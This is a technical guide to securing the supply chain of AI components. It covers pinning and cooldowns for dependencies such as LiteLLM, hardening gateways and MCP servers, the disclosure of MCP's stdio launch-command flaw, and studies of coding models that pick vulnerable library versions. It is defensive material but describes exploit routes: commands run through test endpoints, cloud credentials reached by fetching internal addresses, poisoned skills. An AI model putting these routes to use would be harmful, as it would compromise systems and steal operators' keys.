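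Flaws can also pass from a model to versions adapted from it. Among the flagged models that weren't made for testing, the most widely used was a classifier that detects the mood of a text. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Developers had made 24 adapted versions of it, of which only four had switched to safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without executable code. A reviewer should therefore check the adapted file itself and not rely on the original model's reputation.

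The reviewer should ask for a safetensors file and confirm that the loading code won't accept another format. The code should leave `trust_remote_code` off and name an exact revision of the model, so that the hub can't deliver a newer file unnoticed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face recommends naming a revision but doesn't require it. These precautions greatly reduce the risk, but Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in supposedly secure loading tools, so an unfamiliar model should still run in a process with few permissions.

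### Library versions chosen by a coding model

A coding model can choose the right package from the right publisher and still specify an old version with known vulnerabilities. The code may work, so a developer who only tests whether it works won't notice the problem.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, covering 267 Python libraries. In one test, they told the models to write each library's version in a comment beside the line that loads it. In another, the models listed their libraries in a separate dependency file. The researchers then looked up each version in the package registry and a vulnerability database.

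The models gave a version for 27% to 95% of libraries in the comments, but for only 6% to 59% in the dependency file. With comments, 37% to 56% of answers, depending on the model, used at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Of these vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% had a vulnerability rated high or critical. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's training data ended.

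These rates are probably too high for everyday programming, because the researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. They also filled in the latest release available in February 2026 whenever a model gave no version. The most common vulnerable entry, version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, appeared 400 times across the ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training data of nine of the models ended, so the researchers probably filled in most of those entries themselves.

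There is evidence that language models choose old versions of components. Depending on the model, the median version named was released 9 to 31 months before the training data ended, probably because older versions appear more often in that data. For `requests`, a popular library for contacting websites, 75% of the versions they named were 2.31.0, which has a known vulnerability. The models also named some versions that don't exist, but these are less dangerous because the installation fails.

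Wang and colleagues also found that telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities barely helped. It reduced the share of affected answers by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Giving the models a list of safer versions worked much better, reducing the share to between 11% and 28%. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 46.2% to 10.9%. Some risk remained because the models added libraries that weren't on the list and some libraries had no release without a known vulnerability.

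The study tested models that answered in a single step. A newer agent that can search the registry may choose better versions, but the reviewer can't assume that it did. Before accepting the agent's choices, the reviewer can check them with a tool such as pip-audit, which compares Python packages with current vulnerability data.

Replacing a vulnerable version may take more than a small update. Of the 1,289 vulnerable library versions in the study, only 63 had a release in the same major version without known vulnerabilities. For the others, the team may have to move to a new major version and adapt its code. If no release is free of known vulnerabilities, the team has to check whether its program uses the affected feature or choose another library.

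## Deciding when to accept updates

A component that has passed review will eventually have a new version. A team that installs every release as soon as it comes out gets security fixes early, but is also among the first to run any malware in a release. Never updating avoids new malware but leaves every old vulnerability in place.

Most teams combine several ways of deciding when to accept updates. A team can take the latest version every time, or stay on one version until someone changes it by hand. It can record the exact files it uses in a lock file, or refuse releases younger than a set age, a rule known as a dependency cooldown. It can also install only from a mirror, its own copy of the public registry.

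### How many installations take the latest version

PyPI used the March attack on LiteLLM to estimate how many installations take the newest version automatically. People normally install LiteLLM 15–20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. During the 152 minutes of the attack, they downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute, which is 46% of the normal rate. PyPI rounds this to 40–50%.

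The estimate is rough because it compares one morning with a weekly average. The outside count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes would put the share at 60%. By either figure, about half of all installations pulled in what the attacker had just published.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* looked at the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and checked which versions each one accepted.

| Requirement | Example | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions? |
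|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | `litellm` | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum above the malicious versions | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | Yes |
| Maximum below them | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | No |
| One exact version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | No |

The first three rows add up to 2,054 packages, or 88%. Their maintainers weren't necessarily careless. Libraries usually allow more than one version of LiteLLM because pip can't install two libraries together if they require different exact versions. Whoever builds the finished application therefore has to protect it themselves.

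A maximum version also protects less than the table suggests, because anyone who steals a publishing token can choose the version number. The attacker who hijacked the JavaScript library Axios in March 2026 published malware in both of its release branches within 39 minutes, according to *Dependency cooldowns*. Projects that had limited themselves to the older branch were exposed too.

### Why a hash is safer than a version number

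Fixing a version, as in `litellm==1.80.0`, stops LiteLLM from changing unexpectedly, but its dependencies can still change. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates for JavaScript projects and found that fixing only the direct dependencies increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with at least 498 dependencies, counting transitive ones. About 26% of the GitHub repositories in the study's data were that large.

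The cause is how npm resolves conflicts. If a fixed version doesn't meet another package's requirements, npm can install a second version beside it, which may bring in more dependencies. Pip allows only one version of each package in an environment, so the result may not apply to Python.

Someone else may be able to change the code that a version number refers to. On GitHub, a project marks each version with a tag, and anyone with enough access can move that tag to different code. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* reports that the attackers who hijacked the Trivy scanner moved 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub add-on to malicious code. Pipelines that named an old, trusted version therefore ran the malware.

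LiteLLM's pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy or check the file's hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.

A container image tag can also start pointing to malware, as LiteLLM's `main-stable` did in October. A team can instead name an image by its digest, a hash that changes if the image's contents do. The team then gets either the same image every time or an error.

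### Setting up a lock file

A lock file applies this protection to every package in an application, including transitive dependencies. For Python, `uv lock` or `pip-compile --generate-hashes` can create one. The common command `pip freeze` isn't a substitute because it records only names and versions.

The build must then install from the lock file without changing it. For example, `uv sync --locked` stops with an error if the lock file no longer matches the project's requirements. The team updates the lock file separately and reviews the changes, since one update can replace dozens of packages.

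This arrangement often doesn't cover skills and small scripts. A Python script can list its dependencies in a comment at the top, and `uv run` will install them when the script starts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a skill listed a package without specifying a version. The package was harmless, or didn't exist yet, when a reviewer looked at the skill. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would install it even though no file in the skill had changed. Locking the script's dependencies would have prevented this.

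A file with a valid hash can still be malicious. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that the malicious LiteLLM releases were real uploads with valid hashes. A team that updated its lock file during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash, and the check would have passed. Lock files also protect only the application they belong to. If the team publishes a library, people who install it get dependency versions chosen at install time, not the locked ones.

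### Working out the exposure

The March attack lasted 152 minutes. Suppose a team runs 20 builds a day at random times, and each build installs the latest version. A day has 1,440 minutes, so each build has a 10.6% chance of falling within the attack and an 89.4% chance of missing it. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.894^20, or about 11%, so the team has about an 89% chance of installing the malware at least once.

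A team that updates its lock file once a week, at a random time, has a 1.5% chance of doing so during the attack (152 of the week's 10,080 minutes). Builds between updates don't raise that chance, because they all install the recorded files. A team with a three-day cooldown will not install the malware if somebody finds it and the registry removes it within three days.

| Update method | March attack (152 minutes) | October attack on PyPI (104 minutes) |
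|---|---|---|
| Latest version, 20 builds a day | 89% | 78% |
| Latest version, one build a day | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Lock file, one update a week | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Three-day cooldown | 0% | 0% |

Real builds don't run at random times. If all 20 ran during an eight-hour working day that included the whole March attack, the chance of infection would be over 99.9%. If they all ran overnight, it might be zero.

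The 1.5% is also the risk from a single attack. If ten similar attacks a year hit packages the team uses, a team that updates its lock file weekly would have about a 14% chance of installing malware that year. Adding a cooldown to the lock file removes this risk for attacks that people discover quickly.

### Setting up a cooldown or a mirror

With the setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"`, uv ignores packages uploaded in the last three days. Pip has had an equivalent since version 26.1, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`, which goes in the install section of `pip.conf`. PyPI recommends putting these settings in the user's global configuration, where they apply to every installation on the machine. A setting in one project's folder doesn't apply when a developer runs `pip install litellm` somewhere else.

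*package managers need to cool down* (2026) tracks which tools support cooldowns and lists at least 14 names for the setting. The units also differ between tools. The JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn count in minutes, so someone who enters 7 and expects a week gets seven minutes. GitHub's Dependabot now waits three days by default, while Snyk's update bot waits 21 days and doesn't let users change this. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by only two hours, with no delay for a few trusted publishers or for updates users start manually.

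Cooldowns also depend on a reliable release date. For GitHub's automation add-ons, Dependabot uses the date of the code behind a tag instead of the date of the release. If a project releases 100-day-old code today, the release passes a seven-day cooldown immediately.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted Dependabot's cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026, before it became the default. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. One project, which the researchers excluded, had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so its cooldown appeared in the file but didn't delay anything. A team should therefore test a new cooldown by trying to install a package released that day.

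Cooldowns protect less well against ordinary bugs than against malware, because registries remove malware but usually leave faulty versions available. LiteLLM's incident reports describe a fault in versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 that doubled or tripled some customers' daily spending on models from 4 July 2026. Version 1.91.2 fixed it on 10 July. A team with a seven-day cooldown that updated on 12 July couldn't have installed the fix and might have installed a faulty version instead. Developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping any version that is quickly followed by another, since the second release probably repairs something.

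A company can delay updates on all its machines by having them install from an internal mirror, which accepts a release from the public registry only after, for example, seven days. This covers developers who never changed their settings, as long as the network also blocks direct access to the public registry. Somebody has to run the mirror and handle urgent requests, and an outage can stop every build. If the mirror accepts a malicious release, its copy stays available after the public registry removes the original, so somebody has to delete that copy too.

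### When waiting is dangerous

In April 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers fixed CVE-2026-42208, a vulnerability in how the gateway checked keys. The gateway inserted the key a caller sent into a database query before validating it. An attacker who could reach the gateway could send a database command in place of a key and read the provider keys stored in the database, without needing an account.

Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, gives a timeline from the security company Sysdig, and The Hacker News (2026) gives the date of the fix.

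| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | LiteLLM releases the fix in version 1.83.7 |
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory on its own GitHub page |
| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub's global database lists the advisory, so tools such as Dependabot can see it |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig sees the first attempted attack |

The first attempt Sysdig detected came 36 hours and 7 minutes after the global listing, though its sensors may have missed earlier ones. The attacker went straight for the tables holding keys and credentials and knew their names in LiteLLM. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys, so this is evidence of a fast attempt, not of a successful theft.

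A three-day cooldown would have allowed version 1.83.7 on 22 April, four days before the attempt. A seven-day cooldown would have allowed it on 26 April, the day of the attempt, which was probably too late. Staying on an old version was no safer, because the flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range included the last version before the March malware and 1.83.0, the clean release that followed the attack.

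A cooldown therefore needs an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, another update bot, skip the delay by default when an update fixes a known vulnerability. With pip, a developer can set the delay to zero for a single command and name the exact version needed. The cooldown still applies to everything else.

The exception works only once somebody has labelled the release as a security fix. For the five days before the global listing, most tools would have treated version 1.83.7 as an ordinary update. The listing appeared on a Friday afternoon and the attack came early on Sunday, so a team that reads its alerts on Monday morning would have seen the listing too late, even with the exception. If strangers can reach the gateway, somebody has to be able to install an urgent fix at the weekend or take the gateway offline.

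Attackers can also learn how a vulnerability works from a public patch before users have installed it, which is the reason LiteLLM gives for its private registry. For a later flaw that let outsiders bypass the gateway's login in some configurations, LiteLLM added fixes to several older release lines, so a team could fix the flaw without accepting months of other changes.

*YUL* (2026) notes that update bots run on a schedule and detect an outdated package only after a developer has added it to the repository, and that cooldowns further delay its replacement. A cooldown also does not stop a coding agent from adding an old, vulnerable release, so the team still needs a vulnerability scan.

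It makes sense to vary the update delay by component. A participant in a forum thread opened by carlana pointed out that outsiders have difficulty reaching a flaw in a library deep inside a program, whereas malware in the same library can use the network immediately. Waiting a week to update such a library therefore adds little risk. For an exposed gateway, a three-day delay with a quick response to advisories is better.

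### Does a cooldown rely on other people getting hacked?

William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have stopped most of them. Later attacks were also brief. The malicious telnyx packages were available for 3 hours 42 minutes, and Datadog Security Labs says that even a one-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious Axios releases.

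Ten attacks are a small sample, and it can include only discovered attacks. A seven-day cooldown would have allowed the malicious version of `postmark-mcp` on 24 September 2025, two days before the public OSV database listed it. The same cooldown would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for 33 days. An attacker can also write malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual cooldown, although scanners that analyze the code may still find it.

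The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that a cooldown works only because people without one install the release first, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, it argues, nobody would discover the malware during that week.

Woodruff replied in carlana's thread that people who delay updates are relying on security companies, which scan new packages and have a financial reason to find malware quickly. These companies can examine a release without becoming victims, so malware would still be found if everyone waited. The LiteLLM attack in March, which Woodruff gave as an example, is weak support for this because engineers discovered the malware when it crashed their machines. Scanners might also have caught it, but nobody knows how much later.

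A participant in another forum thread, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, added that a delay gives a project's maintainers time to notice a release they didn't make. This also doesn't depend on someone being compromised first. LiteLLM's maintainers learned of the October release about 80 minutes after it appeared.

The essay proposes moving the delay to the registry. PyPI, for example, would hold each release in a queue for a few days while scanners checked it, and would notify the project's maintainers. Everyone would get the same protection without changing any settings. Debian already holds new packages, normally for two to ten days, before they enter its testing version.

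Woodruff agreed that a queue would be the better design but thought it would be harder to introduce. The registry would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue, and registries such as PyPI don't have the staff or procedures for that. The Ruby community server gem.coop is running a smaller experiment, with an address that holds back new packages for 48 hours. Until the main registries do the same, a company that refuses to use a cooldown gives up its own protection without doing much to protect anyone else.

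### What signatures and attestations prove

A digital signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key, or a particular build pipeline, signed the exact file. A provenance attestation also identifies the source and the build system. Either can expose a file that someone altered after the build or uploaded by another route.

If LiteLLM had been publishing attestations in March, when the attackers bypassed its release pipeline, the malicious versions would have lacked them, and a tool that required attestations could have refused to install those versions. FutureSearch argued at the time that PyPI's Trusted Publishers system would have prevented the attack, because the attackers would have had to compromise the release pipeline as well.

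By October LiteLLM was using that system and signing its images, but the attacker controlled the pipeline, so the malware carried a valid signature. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia had also announced release tags that nobody could move after publication, but the attacker didn't need to move an old tag because version 1.107.0 was new.

More detailed provenance might have helped. The attacker had made the pipeline take its code from a different repository, so a provenance statement naming that repository would have differed from those of earlier releases. But a person or tool would have had to compare the statements before installing the package. If the attacker had put the malicious code in the usual repository, the comparison would have found no difference.

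How users get the key for checking a signature also matters. LiteLLM's instructions, *Verify Docker Image Signature*, recommended fetching the public key from a specific commit, identified by its hash. They also allowed fetching it by release tag, which relies on rules that stop people from moving the tag. An attacker with the organisation owner's token, as in October, could have switched off such rules.

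A team can set its tools to reject a package that arrives without its usual attestation or with one that names an unfamiliar source. A valid attestation does not justify shortening the cooldown.

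## Configuring a component for production use

Even if a component is genuine, correctly signed and up to date, its configuration can allow unauthorized access. Settings that are convenient for a laptop demonstration become dangerous on a server that holds real keys and customer data.

Suppose the company with the support assistant starts buying models from several providers and puts a LiteLLM gateway in front of them. Before the gateway takes real traffic, the company needs to check who can reach it and what they can make it do. Most mistakes don't show in normal use, because the gateway handles legitimate requests just as well with unsafe settings, so most of the checks involve sending requests that should fail.

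### Listening address and login

A program that accepts connections listens on an address. If the address is 127.0.0.1 (localhost), only programs on the same machine can connect. If it is 0.0.0.0, anyone on any network the machine belongs to can try to connect, and for a rented cloud server that may mean the whole internet. People exposed their copies of ComfyUI this way. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists network binding failures as a separate class of threat. Missing access controls were the most common high-severity problem in Kraishan's census of the MCP registry.

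On Linux, the command `ss -ltn` lists the addresses on which a machine is listening. A program in a container normally has to listen on all of the container's addresses for anything outside to reach it, so its exposure depends on how the container publishes its port rather than on the listening address. Docker's option `-p 4000:4000` opens the port on every address of the host machine, whereas `-p 127.0.0.1:4000:4000` opens it only to programs on the host. The most reliable test is to try connecting from outside the company's network.

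A component can also require a credential but issue one to anyone. LangFlow, IBM's open-source tool for building AI workflows, requires a session token before it accepts changes to its settings. But *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a set of April 2026 reports from the software security company OX Security, describes how anyone who opened LangFlow's web page received such a token. OX used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. The count doesn't show how many of them attackers took over.

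A tester should start without credentials and check whether the component will issue them or let anyone register. The tester should then try an empty key, a wrong key and finally the valid key with the fewest permissions. *Exposed by Design* reports that when servers relied on a single fixed token, it was often empty or easy to guess.

MCP servers need two more checks. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says servers must verify every request and never treat a session ID as proof of identity, since anyone who obtains the ID could then act as that user. Servers must also refuse tokens issued for another service. The tester can replay a request with the session ID but without the credential, and then with a valid token for another service. The server should reject both requests.

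Changing a default setting can also create exposure. One of the flaws fixed in LiteLLM 1.83.0 let outsiders bypass the gateway's login, but only where someone had turned on a login method that is off by default. The team should therefore repeat all of these tests after changing a login option.

### Requests from the user's own browser

Listening only on localhost doesn't fully protect a program, because the user's web browser runs on the same machine. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives the example of GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that people run locally. A malicious web page could make the user's browser send a request to GPT Researcher, which would then run the attacker's command, even if the user hadn't opened any port to the internet.

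Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's replies. A setting usually called "allowed origins" lists the sites exempt from this rule, and an asterisk exempts every site. Even a correct list isn't enough, because the browser may still send the request while hiding the reply, and the request alone can do damage. The component should also require a key that browsers don't attach by themselves. A tester can check this by sending a request that changes something, with an invented website in its `Origin` header and no key. If the change goes through, a malicious page could probably make it too.

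The `Host` header, which names the site the caller wants, needs a similar check. LiteLLM's gateway had a second login bypass, fixed in version 1.84.0, that could give outsiders access to its management functions. LiteLLM says that the bypass affected only installations that met three conditions, and that attackers had to be able to reach the gateway with an arbitrary `Host` header. Many companies put a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests first and forwards the acceptable ones, in front of such components. The proxy should reject any request for a name the company doesn't use.

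### Secrets in logs

On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its gateway had been writing credentials into logs. This happened when a guardrail added by a customer, a check on the text going to or from a model, returned the whole request as its result. The gateway recorded this result along with the request's headers, which could contain API keys in plain text. The keys then appeared in spending logs, visible to administrators, and in traces, visible to anyone with access to the company's monitoring system.

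Model calls kept working, so nothing drew attention to the fault, and LiteLLM gives its duration as "Unknown". A team can look for this kind of leak by sending a request with a recognisable fake key and searching every log and monitoring system for it, including those that outside suppliers run. A request that fails is also worth sending, because error messages often contain more detail than normal log entries. The team should repeat the check after adding a guardrail or a new logging service.

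Removing keys from the logs but keeping a short fingerprint of each one lets staff still tell which key somebody used. This is better than switching off logs altogether, which would make a later break-in much harder to investigate.

### Test endpoints and CVE-2026-42271

Features that start programs are the most dangerous. In the method that the MCP documentation calls stdio, an AI application starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings, such as `python myapp.py`, and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. This is reasonable when only the machine's owner can edit the settings. If an application on a shared server lets other people edit them, those people can run programs on that server.

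OX Security found that the command runs even if it doesn't produce a working MCP server. The application returns an error, but only after running the command, so an error message doesn't mean the attempt failed.

LiteLLM's gateway lets administrators add MCP servers for their users and has two endpoints (addresses that accept requests) for testing a server before saving it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), these endpoints accepted a complete configuration, including the command, and ran it with the gateway's own privileges. Any valid gateway key was enough to run a command this way, although The Hacker News (2026) reports that saving a server already required the administrator role.

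The support company's assistant would hold a gateway key to call models, and every package in the assistant's process could read that key. An attacker who stole it should be able to do little more than run up a bill. With this flaw, though, a malicious PDF-reading package could have used the key to run programs on the gateway's machine and from there reach the keys for every provider.

LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7. The gateway now accepts only seven programs as launch commands, unless an administrator adds more. It checks the program's name when a request arrives and again just before starting the program, which catches entries saved before the update. The preview endpoints now require the administrator role.

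The role requirement probably matters most. The seven permitted programs include `python`, `node` and `docker`, which can run any code they receive, and LiteLLM describes a check on the program's name but none on the instructions passed to it. A company should therefore assume that anyone with the administrator role can still run commands on the gateway's machine, and give that role to few people.

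LiteLLM emphasised in April that nobody could exploit the flaw without a valid key. The Hacker News reports that the security company Horizon3.ai has since bypassed that requirement by combining the flaw with another in Starlette, a web framework. On 8 June the US agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. The fix had been available for 50 days by then, so even users with a long cooldown could have installed it in time.

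Some companies had the flaw without having chosen LiteLLM, because they used products that include the gateway. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42271* lists two of the company's products that do, Ansible Automation Platform and OpenShift AI. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37185* recommended that anyone who couldn't update at once block the two preview endpoints at the reverse proxy. Searching for CVE-2026-42271 is a little confusing because LiteLLM discusses the preview endpoints under another number, CVE-2026-30623, which also covers creating and editing MCP servers.

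A tester can check whether a gateway has the fix by calling the preview endpoints with an ordinary key, which the gateway should now refuse with a 403 error. The same method works for other components. Their documentation usually lists the endpoints, and those with "test", "preview" or "debug" in their names are worth calling with the key that has the fewest permissions, because a function meant for testing an operation often actually performs it.

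### The dispute over MCP's launch command

LiteLLM's flaw was one of many that OX Security found. On 15 April 2026, OX published the results of more than 30 reports to software makers. It traced the problem to the official MCP libraries, which run any command an application passes to them. The table groups the products OX named according to what went wrong in each.

| Weak point | Products | What an attacker needed | Status in OX's reports |
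|---|---|---|---|
| Settings open to strangers | LangFlow, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Network access, or for GPT Researcher a user who visits a malicious page | No fix listed |
| Settings open to ordinary users | LiteLLM, Bisheng, LangBot | A key or account; anyone could register with Bisheng | LiteLLM and Bisheng fixed; LangBot vulnerable up to version 4.10.0 |
| A list of permitted programs that OX got around | Upsonic, Flowise | Access to the MCP settings | Upsonic added a warning; unclear for Flowise |
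| Local servers missing from the settings page but still accepted by the server | DocsGPT, Letta | An altered request, and for Letta an account | Both fixed on the suppliers' own sites |
| A coding tool that could edit its own settings | Windsurf | A user who passed malicious web content to the tool | No fix listed |

The evidence for these flaws is fairly strong. OX Security ran commands on six live services, and LiteLLM confirmed and fixed its flaw. Of the ten CVE entries in its April list, OX marked three as patched, one as answered with a warning and six only as reported. The list doesn't show that the maintainers agreed with those six reports.

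The estimate of 200,000 servers is much weaker. OX wrote that there were more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total", but gave no method for the last figure. The headline on OX Security's page for the full report omits "up to". The download count doesn't show how many instances are vulnerable, because a copy of the library is vulnerable in this way only if the application around it lets an untrusted person or text set the command. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose company makes an MCP server, checked that server against OX's findings. Smimite writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that OX's work is worth reading but that its technical finding is narrower than the headline suggests.

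OX also counts malicious directory listings as a route of attack, after getting a trial entry into 9 of 11 MCP directories. This is a problem for whoever reviews components, because a person who installs a malicious server runs its code no matter how carefully the library handles the launch command.

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was expected. "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability," it wrote in a statement quoted by ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Its reason was that the user has to approve the change to the settings file. LangChain, whose adapter passes commands to the same library, also called the behaviour expected. Other makers told OX that their products exist to run code, or that they run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't reach other users' data. OX accepts the point about sandboxes but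 notes that an attacker could still use the computing power for free.

OX replied that "Developers are not security engineers" and that thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the same trap. It proposed that the library accept only commands the developer has listed in advance, or at least make developers turn on a clearly named unsafe mode before it runs any others.

Anthropic has a good argument that the check belongs in the application. Starting a program from a command is an ordinary function that Python itself offers, and only the application, not the library, has the information needed to determine whether a command came from the machine's owner or from a stranger's web form. The reply about user approval fits a coding tool that asks before editing a settings file on a laptop, but not LangFlow, where the person entering the command could be the attacker.

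OX is right that the design invites mistakes, since so many separate teams made the same one. A developer filling in `StdioServerParameters` may well think of it as a connection setting. But a general list of permitted programs in the library would have had the same weakness that OX exploited in Flowise and Upsonic, where it passed its own command to an allowed program. Letting users choose only from complete commands would be safer, but it would break tools whose users need to add their own servers. An unsafe mode wouldn't block anything by itself, but it would have taken little work to add and would have alerted developers to the risk.

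### What changed in MCP after April

Anthropic updated its security policy after OX's report. According to ITPro, it now advises caution with stdio and leaves developers responsible for securing their code. By July, the Model Context Protocol project's security page stated that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that anyone running local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation.

The protocol version released on 28 July strengthened authorization, meaning the rules for logging in to remote servers (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). For example, applications must now tie saved client credentials to the login system that issued them and may not reuse them with another (Model Context Protocol change list, 2026). These changes don't help with a local launch command.

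Before the dispute, the Model Context Protocol project already required applications that install a local server with one click to first show the user the exact command in full and get consent. This protects a user who reads the command on their own laptop, but it can't protect a shared server from the person who typed the command.

An integrator should therefore assume that the library will run any command it receives. If the application needs only hosted MCP servers, the safest choice is to switch off local ones. Otherwise an administrator can write the complete commands and let users pick from them. The application has to enforce either restriction on the server, because leaving an option off the settings page didn't protect DocsGPT or Letta. A coding tool shouldn't be able to edit its own MCP settings without showing the user the change.

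A tester can submit a configuration that names a harmless program outside the approved list, then read the reply and check whether a new process started on the machine. Confining the whole application limits the damage if one of these checks fails.

### A scan of live MCP servers

For *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Nicolás Padilla searched the public internet for MCP servers in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla collected up to 4,110 possible addresses per run from 11 sources, including package registries and internet scanners, and sent each one an opening MCP message. Over the four runs, 640 different servers answered correctly. Padilla tested 414 of them with automated probes and confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand.

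In the best-known result, 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant one service limited access to another. The share without any login is lower, because some of the 380 used an API key or a fixed token, which can be adequate if the operator manages it well. The third run recorded separately whether servers required any credential, and 106 of 464 (23%) let a caller use their tools without one.

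Both percentages are probably too high for MCP servers in general. Padilla excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, so every server in the sample accepted at least that message from an unauthenticated client. The percentages also don't cover local servers, which an internet scan can't reach.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let users run system commands without authentication. The number of servers may be smaller, because one server can offer many tools. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and inputs and sent at most harmless test commands, so some may have been less powerful than they looked. Even so, a tool of this kind on an open server lets any visitor run system commands, as LiteLLM's preview endpoints did for anyone with a key.

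Features that fetch web addresses can be nearly as dangerous. A document-processing server called epwforge would fetch any address a caller gave it, including the internal address where a cloud machine gets its temporary credentials. A request to that address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that didn't exist. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect. Padilla took it as proof that the server could reach the credentials, but didn't retrieve any, so the test doesn't prove that an attacker could have. The maintainer fixed the problem by limiting the tool to approved addresses. An operator can check for it by asking the component to fetch a page from an internal test server, which it should refuse to do.

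The automated results are less reliable than the 68 confirmed vulnerabilities. For example, the probes flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, while Kraishan's census found none, though Padilla's category also includes tools whose definitions change between calls. Padilla hasn't yet measured how often the probes raise false alarms, and one person did all the manual checking.

Of the 464 servers found on 21 July, 193 (42%) had gone three days later, which suggests that a large share were experiments. But only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated critical (22%) disappeared in that time. Padilla suspects that the most dangerous servers tend to support real work. The numbers are small, and a server that disappears may come back at another address with the same fault.

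Padilla blames the defaults more than the developers. MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on one machine, where the operating system controls who can use them, and the standard command for creating a server still sets it up without a login. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis also once shipped with open network access, and many operators had to secure them afterwards. Padilla wants the MCP libraries to require OAuth on network servers unless the developer switches it off. That would protect people who never think about the setting, but it would make a first demonstration slower.

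### What published advisories miss

Teams often rely on published advisories to learn about flaws in their components. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms related to language models. They found only known kinds of coding error. The most common included letting input run as code (24 advisories), letting it alter a command (22) and loading untrusted data unsafely (22).

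Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by the risks they posed to an AI system, and their labels agreed well. They assigned 44% to the supply chain, 20% to excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power, and 18% to prompt injection, in which text steers a model against its user's wishes. Some advisories (37%) had more than one label. The supply chain category also includes ordinary flaws in packages that other people use, so the 44% doesn't measure how often suppliers are attacked.

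The sample has some limits. Shifat and colleagues found the advisories by keyword, and 35 of the 295 concerned packages unrelated to language models. The sample also overrepresents projects that look hard for flaws and publish them. GitHub's records don't show whether a flaw involves a model, so the researchers had to work this out by reading about all 133 packages.

The larger gap for someone configuring a component is that advisories describe faults in the published code, not unsafe settings. A scanner that relies on them can detect that a company's gateway is vulnerable to CVE-2026-42271 but will miss a fully patched gateway that listens on 0.0.0.0 and accepts an empty key.

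## Connecting hosted services to mail, files and other accounts

Because the vendor controls the software of a hosted service, such as the note-taking app in the support company's inventory, a customer can't test its settings the way it can test those of a gateway it runs itself. The customer mainly decides what the app may do in the customer's accounts, and an employee often decides this in a few seconds by clicking "allow".

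### What happens when someone clicks "allow"

Most of these connections use OAuth. Suppose an employee connects the note-taking app to a Google calendar.

1. The app sends the employee's browser to Google with the app's ID and a list of the permissions it wants, known as scopes.
2. Google asks the employee to log in, with a second factor if the account uses one. This happens on Google's own site, so the app never sees the password.
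3. Google shows the scopes, and the employee clicks "allow".
4. Google sends the browser back to the app with a code that works once and soon expires.
5. The app's server sends Google the code and a secret that proves which app it is. Google returns an access token and, if the app asked for one, a refresh token.
6. The app attaches the access token to each request for calendar data. When that token expires, typically after about an hour, the app uses the refresh token to get another.

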